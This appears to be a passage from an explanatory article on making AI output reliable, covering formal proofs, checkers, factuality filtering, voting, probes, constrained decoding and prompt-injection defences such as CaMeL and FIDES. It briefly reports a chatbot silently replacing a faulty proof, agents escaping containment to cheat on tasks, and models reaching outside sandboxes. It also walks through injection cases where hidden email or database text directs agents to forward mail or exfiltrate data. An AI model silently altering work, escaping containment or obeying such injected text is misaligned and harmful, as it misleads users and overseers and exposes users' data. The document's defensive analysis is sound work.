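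A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this proof in Lean, ChatGPT replaced it with a correct one without saying so, and Lean accepted the new proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof might have concluded that the original was sound.

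Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean version needs five, so the Lean version proves less than the paper states. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that it still needs ordinary review.

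Many AI results have no formal proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. The post recommends several tests to run before relying on AI-written Lean code, and says that nobody had yet applied them systematically to these papers.

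### Weaker checkers for code and citations

Formal proof can also cover software. Cook suggests proving that a company's security policies don't contradict each other, or that an automated contract never exceeds a maximum liability. Most programs have no exact specification, though, so developers usually test them on a limited number of inputs.

Suppose a model writes a program that identifies leap years by checking only whether the year is divisible by 4. The program is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a developer could test all 199 and find no errors. But it gets 2100 wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Generating programs until one passes the tests makes this problem worse, because the first to pass may fit the tests only by chance.

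Sometimes the system can check each result as the program produces it. If a program sorts a list of names, a few lines of code can confirm that the output is in order and contains exactly the same names as the input. The check works for every list, including lists that nobody tested, even if the sorting program has bugs. This method requires answers that are easier to check than to produce, which is true of sorting and factoring but not of summarizing a contract.

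The easiest thing to check about a legal citation is whether the case exists. A program can look up the volume and page in a register and compare the names of the parties. The accuracy of this check depends on the register. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* showed through a comparison that an incomplete register causes the check to block real cases.

Someone has to read a real case to determine whether it supports the argument, which a lookup can't do. If another language model does the reading, it will also make mistakes. The text-generating models in Demir's test often picked a holding even when none of the options was correct. A model that did the same when checking citations would approve many that it should reject.

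Suppose that of 100 citations, 5 don't exist, 10 are real but don't support the argument, and 85 are good. The lookup removes the 5 that don't exist, but more than a tenth of the remaining 95 are still bad. If a second check catches 80% of those that don't support the argument and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, about 83 citations remain, of which 2 are bad. The second check also removes about four good citations, which a lawyer would have to restore by hand.

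Retrieval is meant to prevent these errors by giving the model real documents before it answers. It can still go wrong if the search misses the leading case or finds one that a later court overruled, or if the model misreads what it finds. Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools, counting both false answers and answers that cited a source that didn't support them.

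Those tools are now old, and in the 2026 NitiBench+ tests on Thai law, proprietary models with a search tool invented almost no citations. The two audits aren't directly comparable, because Magesh and colleagues also counted other errors, which are harder for retrieval to prevent. The newer result is good evidence that a modern system with search rarely makes up a case, but weak evidence that it reads the case correctly.

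### Removing the claims most likely to be false

Many answers contain both true and false claims, and a system can remove the doubtful ones and keep the rest. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. In one example, an answer describes Abraham Lincoln as the 16th president, born in Idaho. Lincoln was born in Kentucky, so removing the birthplace makes the answer correct.

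The method splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. The most useful score came from generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many of them contained the claim. To decide how high a score a claim needs, people first label the claims in n sample answers as true or false. Each sample answer then has a lowest safe threshold, at which every claim that survives is true. The system sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

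⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the failure rate that the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. It removes every claim in a new answer that scores below this threshold. The guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is correct) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 99 labelled answers and an α of 10%, the system uses the 90th-lowest threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its safe threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100. In 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the threshold the system uses, so every remaining claim is correct. This holds regardless of how the model works or how good its confidence scores are, although poor scores force the system to remove more claims.

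Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, labelling 50 answers from each of three datasets by hand. Fewer than a third of the short biographies were entirely correct before filtering. Filtering raised the share to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, removing only a tenth of the claims raised it by about as much.

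The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the labelled ones. It no longer applies if a hospital sets its threshold using questions about common illnesses and doctors then ask about rare ones. Even when the questions are similar, the guarantee covers only the average across them. A system could be right on all of the easy questions, which make up 80% of the total, and on half of the hard ones, and still meet a 90% target. Accuracy also varies with the sample of labelled answers. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing on the other, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

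An empty answer counts as correct, so the method can meet its guarantee without being useful. In one of the mathematics problems, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It got the middle term wrong and answered 3i instead of i. The filtered version kept the two correct steps, which don't answer the question. Removing a step can also leave a later step unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to chains of reasoning, where claims depend on each other.

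### Voting when nothing can check the answer

If no checker exists, a system can ask several times and take the majority answer. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong and agree with each other. If wrong answers always agree, which is the worst case, the chance of this is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

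or 2.8%. If instead all three answers are always right or wrong together, the error stays at 10% and the extra two are a waste of money. Real models are somewhere in between. Suppose a model always gets 5% of questions wrong in the same way, and makes independent errors on the rest that bring its total error rate to 10%. Voting among three then reduces the error rate to about 5.8%, and no number of votes can reduce it below 5%.

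This limits how much voting can help a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, whose failures in *Humanity's First Exam* nearly all recurred on every try. Voting can even lower accuracy. If each answer is right 40% of the time and the wrong ones agree, a majority vote of three is right only 35% of the time.

Where errors are independent, though, voting can make very long tasks possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that makes one error per thousand moves has practically no chance of getting them all right.

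The system gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system kept collecting answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. If p is the chance that a single vote is right, and all the wrong votes agree, the chance of completing s moves without an error is

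(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

The table shows the result for a million-move puzzle if one vote in a thousand is wrong.

| Required lead, k | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, and the system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks would not need many more votes per move.

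The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was not quite true. On some moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced these shared errors by discarding any reply that was in the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens. The model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such replies, so correcting their format, as an earlier version of the system did, let more shared errors through.

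The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to devise one. Each move had one correct answer, so the system could compare answers exactly, and a short description of the position contained everything the next copy needed. The moves were about equally hard, and the researchers knew the solution, which a few lines of ordinary code can produce without error, so they could measure the model's error rate in advance and choose k to match.

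Voting is less suited to writing a legal brief, because two good paragraphs can use different words, there is no agreed way to break the work into tiny steps, and a poor strategy at the start can spoil everything after it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether the system could carry out a known plan, though they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where it had to find the steps itself. Voting is therefore most useful for the routine parts of a task, such as copying figures from a thousand invoices.

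### Detectors that read a model's internal state

A detector can look at the activations inside the network instead of comparing the model's answers. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Nguyen and colleagues' work on unanswerable questions suggests that the activations contain useful information. But a probe may detect something real about the model's input without predicting whether the answer will be wrong.

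In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic problems with two to four steps. One model ran both with and without extended reasoning. The researchers replaced the result of one step with a wrong number, such as one ten times too large, and let the model continue. Given one altered problem and one unaltered problem, a probe picked out the altered one more than 98% of the time. But the same probe did little better than chance at predicting which altered problems would end in a wrong answer.

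A system that reacted to the probe's warnings had mixed results. Telling the model to recheck its work, or regenerating the previous step, turned about as many correct answers wrong as it corrected. A third approach generated several possible next steps and kept the one whose activations looked least like an error. On one Llama model, this corrected four answers and turned none wrong, but it did less well on others. The results show that developers need to test whether a detector predicts the failures that matter, though they don't rule out better detectors for larger models, since these were small models on artificial problems.

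A detector that works today may also stop working after the model's next update. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked seven open models whether they could answer certain questions, and used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a score. After training on new facts, all seven models answered more questions correctly, but in six of them the score became worse at separating the questions they could answer from those they couldn't. In the worst case, it was little better than random guessing. Further training the models to judge what they could answer made the score better than it had been originally, so a company that updates its model needs to recalibrate its detector each time.

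### Whether detection is possible in principle

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies detection with a version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game. An adversary picks the set of true statements from a known list of candidate sets and reveals its members one by one. The detector sees these statements and can check whether any particular statement is among the model's possible outputs. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right verdict about whether the model ever produces a false statement.

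They prove that this is possible exactly when the detector could also identify which candidate the adversary picked. For most lists it can't, so a detector that is given only true statements must sometimes fail.

The integer example shows why. Suppose again that the truth is either all the integers or all those from some starting point upwards, and that the model can output any integer. The adversary reveals −2 and the numbers above it. If the truth starts at −2, the model hallucinates whenever it outputs −3, so the detector must eventually report a hallucination. As soon as it does, the adversary reveals −3 and continues as if the truth started there. The detector must eventually report a hallucination again, and the adversary then reveals −4. If this goes on forever, the truth is all the integers, so the model never hallucinated, but the detector reported a hallucination infinitely many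 times.

Including false statements labeled as false removes the problem. If −3 is labeled false, the detector can immediately conclude that the model can hallucinate, and if no such example ever appears, it can keep classifying the model as accurate. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for every countable list of candidates when the detector receives both true and false statements with correct labels.

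The impossibility result applies to a detector that has to infer the truth from examples, not to a program that can look up a citation in a register to check that the case exists. It also concerns whether a model ever errs, rather than whether a particular answer is wrong. The positive result sets no limit on how many labelled examples the detector will need. Still, a legal publisher that wants to train a detector has good reason to collect its research tool's mistakes, labelled as such, as well as accurate text.

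## Designing systems that limit a model's errors

Checkers and detectors evaluate output that the model has already produced. Designers can also limit what the model can write or do. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they can hold on every input, but each limit covers only certain kinds of error.

### Forcing a valid form

Programs often need a model's output in a strict format such as JSON, which stores data as names and values between braces. Constrained decoding guarantees the format by ruling out tokens that would break it. Before the software picks each token, a parser works out which ones the format allows. In an example from *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), the model has just written an opening brace, so only a quotation mark, which starts a name, or a closing brace may follow. The software sets every other token's raw score to −∞,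 and softmax then gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero. The permitted tokens keep their relative probabilities, as *XGrammar* (2024) explains. If the model had put 6% on the quotation mark, 2% on the closing brace and 92% on forbidden tokens, the first two would rise to 75% and 25%.

Constraining a model's output to a grammar gives a narrow worst-case guarantee. According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), a completed output always fits the grammar, but the model may not finish and the content may be wrong. For example, a citation can fit the required format even if the case it cites is invented.

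The rules can cover more than punctuation. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Synchromesh, a system that also enforces rules about types and scope in computer code, such as where a program may use a variable. A decoder could similarly allow only citations from a register of real cases, though a real case may still not support the argument.

Masking can also cause errors. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that the mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write it. Suppose a form field must contain either a docket number, such as "No. 21-476", or the word "unknown". The model's most likely answer is "No case supports this", so it puts 90% on "No" and 10% on "unknown". The mask allows "No" because a docket number can start that way. The model would then write a full stop only 1% of the time, but the mask forbids everything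 else, so the model has to invent a number. By the model's unmasked probabilities, "unknown" was about 11 times as likely as all the docket numbers together (0.1 against 0.9 × 0.01), but with the mask the model writes "unknown" only 10% of the time.

Correcting this exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all the valid endings, which is generally impractical. *GrammarRL* instead trains the model with the mask in place. A simpler precaution is to let the field accept several natural ways of saying there is no answer.

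### How CaMeL handles an email

In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in emails or web pages that an agent reads, and the agent may obey them. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one sequence of tokens, and training can only make it less likely to confuse the two. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a system that doesn't rely on the model to tell them apart. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between a model that plans and a model that reads.

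Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program with three steps:

1. Fetch the last email.
2. Ask the reading model for Bob's address, and accept only text in the form of an email address.
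3. Send the reminder to that address.

Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to forward all the user's mail to an attacker and to report the attacker's address as Bob's. The planning model never reads the email, so the instructions can't change the program, which has no step for forwarding mail. The reading model sees the instructions, but it has no tools and can only return an answer.

That answer could still be the attacker's address, which has a valid form. CaMeL therefore runs the program in a special interpreter that tags every value with its source. The address came from an email, so its tag marks it as untrusted. Before each action, the interpreter applies a rule. It always lets the program fetch the last email, but it lets the program send a message only to a trusted recipient. If the address isn't already trusted in the user's settings, the interpreter can stop and prompt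 the user.

Text in an email therefore can't add an action to the plan, however easily it fools the reading model. The rules can also prevent misuse of the planned actions, if they are the right rules and the interpreter applies them correctly. CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the planning model understood the request or that a message is true. If the user asks for a summary, a malicious email can still make the summary false. Willison also worries that users will have to approve so many actions that they start approving everything.

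### The cost in completed tasks

A program written in advance can't add a step when an early result shows that the task needs one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks and found that this was the main cause of failure. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests had no rules on individual actions, so they measure only the effect of setting the plan in advance.

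CaMeL completes fewer tasks when its rules are on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. It completed 18 of 48 runs with the rules on, about half as many as with them off. In a larger comparison on AgentDojo, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's competing design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The comparison used a version of CaMeL's published code adapted to a different interface, so it may understate what a well-adjusted version could do.

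*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which is less rigid. It plans one action at a time and normally hides untrusted text from the planning model, but the model can obtain a restricted answer about that text. If the task is to add a meeting to the calendar when an email requests one, the planning model can receive a "yes" or "no" without seeing the email. An attacker might cause the wrong answer but can't use it to write a new instruction.

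With its rules on, FIDES allowed no real injections, while an ordinary agent without rules allowed 152. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each system completed with GPT-4o.

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

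The loss in completed tasks depends partly on the model. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an early reasoning model.

### Successors and remaining gaps

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent and can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three CaMeL agents to summarize job applications from a database and send the summary to someone on Slack. They had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data.

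Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks any tool's output from entering the instructions. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL's completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of separate CaMeL agents, but only 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models.

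CaMeL's tags can also miss information. In an example adapted from Garby and colleagues, a program starts with two variables, A and B, both set to "true". If the user's bank balance is above $10,000, the program sets A to "false". If A is still "true", the program then sets B to "false". When the balance is high, the program skips this last step, so CaMeL never tags B as secret. But B is still "true" only because the balance is high, and the program can reveal B to an outsider without breaking a rule. An email can't cause the planning model to write such a program, because that model never reads the email, so this leak matters most when the planning model is unreliable.

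Garby and colleagues designed a programming language, LLMbda, that closes this gap, and proved its security properties in Lean. Roughly, changing secret data can't change what an outsider sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. A similar guarantee stops untrusted data from influencing protected actions, unless the program declares some of that data trustworthy. An agent written in LLMbda completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

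The two failures point to a limit that tracking can't remove. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. If the agent can't declare the file trustworthy, the attack fails, but so does the same task with a genuine file. The text has the same source whether the file is genuine or altered, so the agent would have to judge whether the payment itself looks suspicious.

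Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents by having the planning model write a plan with many branches, such as what to do if a cookie banner appears. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection. An attacker can't add a branch but can influence which one the agent takes. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner can lead the agent to click through to a malicious site. Rules are little help here, because the position of a click doesn't show what the click will do.

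A simpler defence is to take away dangerous tools before the agent reads anything untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this works for agents with a fixed plan. Suppose an agent looks up Alice's account number, then summarizes an email containing an instruction to open a web address that includes the number. The attack fails if the agent has lost web access by the time it opens the email.

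Dongol's security standard compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the imaginary one wouldn't also reveal. An assistant that sends Alice's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting can count as secure, because Alice authorized it to.

The theorem assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single action, and that the secret data doesn't affect when the model obeys an instruction. It covers what the attacker can read in the agent's messages, but not what the messages' exact timing might reveal. It also doesn't show that the agent is useful, since an agent that loses its email tool before reading a message can't reply to it.

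### Gates that withhold answers

Restricting a model's actions does little to stop it from inventing facts. For that, a system can include an abstention gate, a separate component that determines whether the system gives an answer. The gate can come before the model that answers, as in Yamin and colleagues' routed system, or after it.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate of the second kind. It calculates a score from three numbers between 0 and 1:

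S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A is the share of three answers that agree, and P measures how similar the answer remains when the question is reworded. C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the documents supplied with the question. The gate withholds the answer if S is above 0.55. Only ten of the 50 test questions had a supported answer. The table shows how often each arrangement hallucinated, mostly by answering when it should have abstained.

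| Model | No protection | Told to abstain if unsure | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction accounted for most of the reduction in errors. Adding the gate made no difference to the two stronger models and prevented one error in 50 by the weakest. However, the instruction also made the two stronger models abstain on one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate alone blocked none of them.

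The gate failed mainly on questions where two documents contradicted each other. GPT-4o usually picked one document and repeated its claim consistently. Hintsanen reports that in these cases A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. Even these minimums give a score of 0.54, just under the limit, so the gate let the answers through.

Another test had 100 questions and no documents. When told to abstain, GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on only 62, but the gate blocked all 100 of its answers, so a gate can enforce abstention when a weak model doesn't follow its instructions. However, Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true, so the test doesn't show that the gate can separate true answers from false ones. All three models are old, and a stronger model would probably need a better gate.

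### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, proposes a system with no goals of its own, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls "Scientist AI". Its world model produces theories that could explain the available evidence, and its inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to any question. Between questions, the system keeps no memory that could support a long-term plan.

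The Scientist AI proposal is aimed mainly at agents that pursue goals nobody intended. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) cites recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on their tasks. If Scientist AI works as planned, it should also reduce incoherence, because all its probabilities would come from the same set of theories.

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Suppose the agent proposes to delete some files. One theory, with a probability of 80%, gives a 1% chance that this will cause serious harm, and another, with a probability of 20%, gives a 30% chance. The overall chance is

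0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.068

or 6.8%. If the limit is 5%, the guardrail blocks the action. The agent's stated intentions don't enter the calculation, so a persuasive explanation wouldn't help unless it changed the theories.

The estimate depends on the quality of the theories. If the system omitted the second one, the estimate would be 1% and the agent could go ahead. Weighing every possible theory exactly is also impractical. The short-term plans use neural networks for both parts, according to *AI and World Models* (2026), so the networks' errors remain a concern. The paper suggests using Scientist AI to build an "Engineer AI" that would write programs with proofs of their safety, which ordinary software would check.

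LawZero, a non-profit organization that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing Scientist AI. By July 2026 it had produced a formal safety case, a structured argument that the design is safe, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). In September, Fortin's *ALL IN 2026* (2026) reported that Canada and Germany would provide up to $300 million. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under development. The case for Scientist AI is therefore mostly theoretical, and its developers would still have to show that a working guardrail's probabilities are accurate for dangerous actions, which are rare.

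### World models that predict consequences

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that predicting tokens is the wrong basis for intelligence. He says errors accumulate over a long answer because each token has a small chance of making the answer irrecoverably wrong. He also argues that a model learns too little about the physical world from text alone.

LeCun's alternative is to train a network to predict how the important features of a situation will change, rather than every pixel or word. An agent can then predict the results of several actions, rule out any that would break a safety limit, and choose the one that best meets its goal. The aim is to keep the system from acting without considering the consequences. As with the chemical plant in the guaranteed safe AI proposal, the safety limit is only as reliable as the predictions.

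Meta tested part of this idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using the model succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings. This is evidence that such a model can plan simple movements, but it doesn't show that the approach would stop a system from inventing a court case.

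The argument about accumulating errors is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often correct themselves, and a checker can discard failed attempts. This is how OpenAI's agents could write so much text on the Navier–Stokes problem and still produce a valid proof.

### Joining networks to symbolic reasoning

Neural-symbolic systems combine a network with software that follows exact logical rules. The software checks the network's output or works out what follows from it. For example, a model can write proofs that Lean checks.

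Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, apply the idea to an agent's plans. CaMeL checks each action only when the agent is about to take it, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole plan. CaMeLoT checks the plan before the agent does anything. In one example, the agent helps a company's security team, which requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. In the system's logic, the rule is

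Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host, isolation))

A planning model writes a program that reads an alert, confirms it and disconnects the computer if the alert is important. CaMeLoT turns this program into a diagram of every order in which its steps could run. A standard program called a model checker searches the diagram for violations and finds a path that disconnects the computer without approval. CaMeLoT sends a description of this path to the planning model, which adds an approval step, and the check runs again. The system can also require that something eventually happens, for example that the agent closes every ticket it opens.

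Nikolaou and colleagues built the system and tested it on rules from AgentDojo and from security work. It could check a broad class of these rules before the agent called any tool. It treats loops as if they could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans. A language model can also make mistakes when translating a written rule into logic, and the checker would then enforce the wrong rule. The method removes logical errors from plans but can't verify that the alert is true.

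### Whether better language models would be enough

Some of these designs may prove unnecessary if language models keep improving. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, injected instructions succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. The newest Claude models also reach outside their sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did, and some models now rarely guess when they don't know a fact. These improvements didn't require replacing the language model.

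*Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025) leaves open whether reliability will come from small changes to language models or from a new kind of system. It notes that many people are working on hallucination because whoever fixes it could make a lot of money. This could mean that a solution is close, or that the problem is unusually hard, since it has lasted for years despite the effort. Progress since then supports the view that a solution is close for work that can be checked, such as mathematics, but is weaker evidence either way for work that nobody can check.

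Relying on better models is hardest to justify when someone is trying to make them fail. GPT-5.5's perfect score came from a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating it as general resistance, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model included. Dongol cites work in which attackers who adapted their methods got past twelve recent defences. Florian Tramèr, who helped create CaMeL, said in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models had become better at separating instructions from data but were still far from reliable. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

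An improved model may well be enough for a user who asks for a recipe and can tolerate an occasional mistake. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can move money needs limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. Better models also make those limits less disruptive, since the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL was smaller for the strongest models than for the others.
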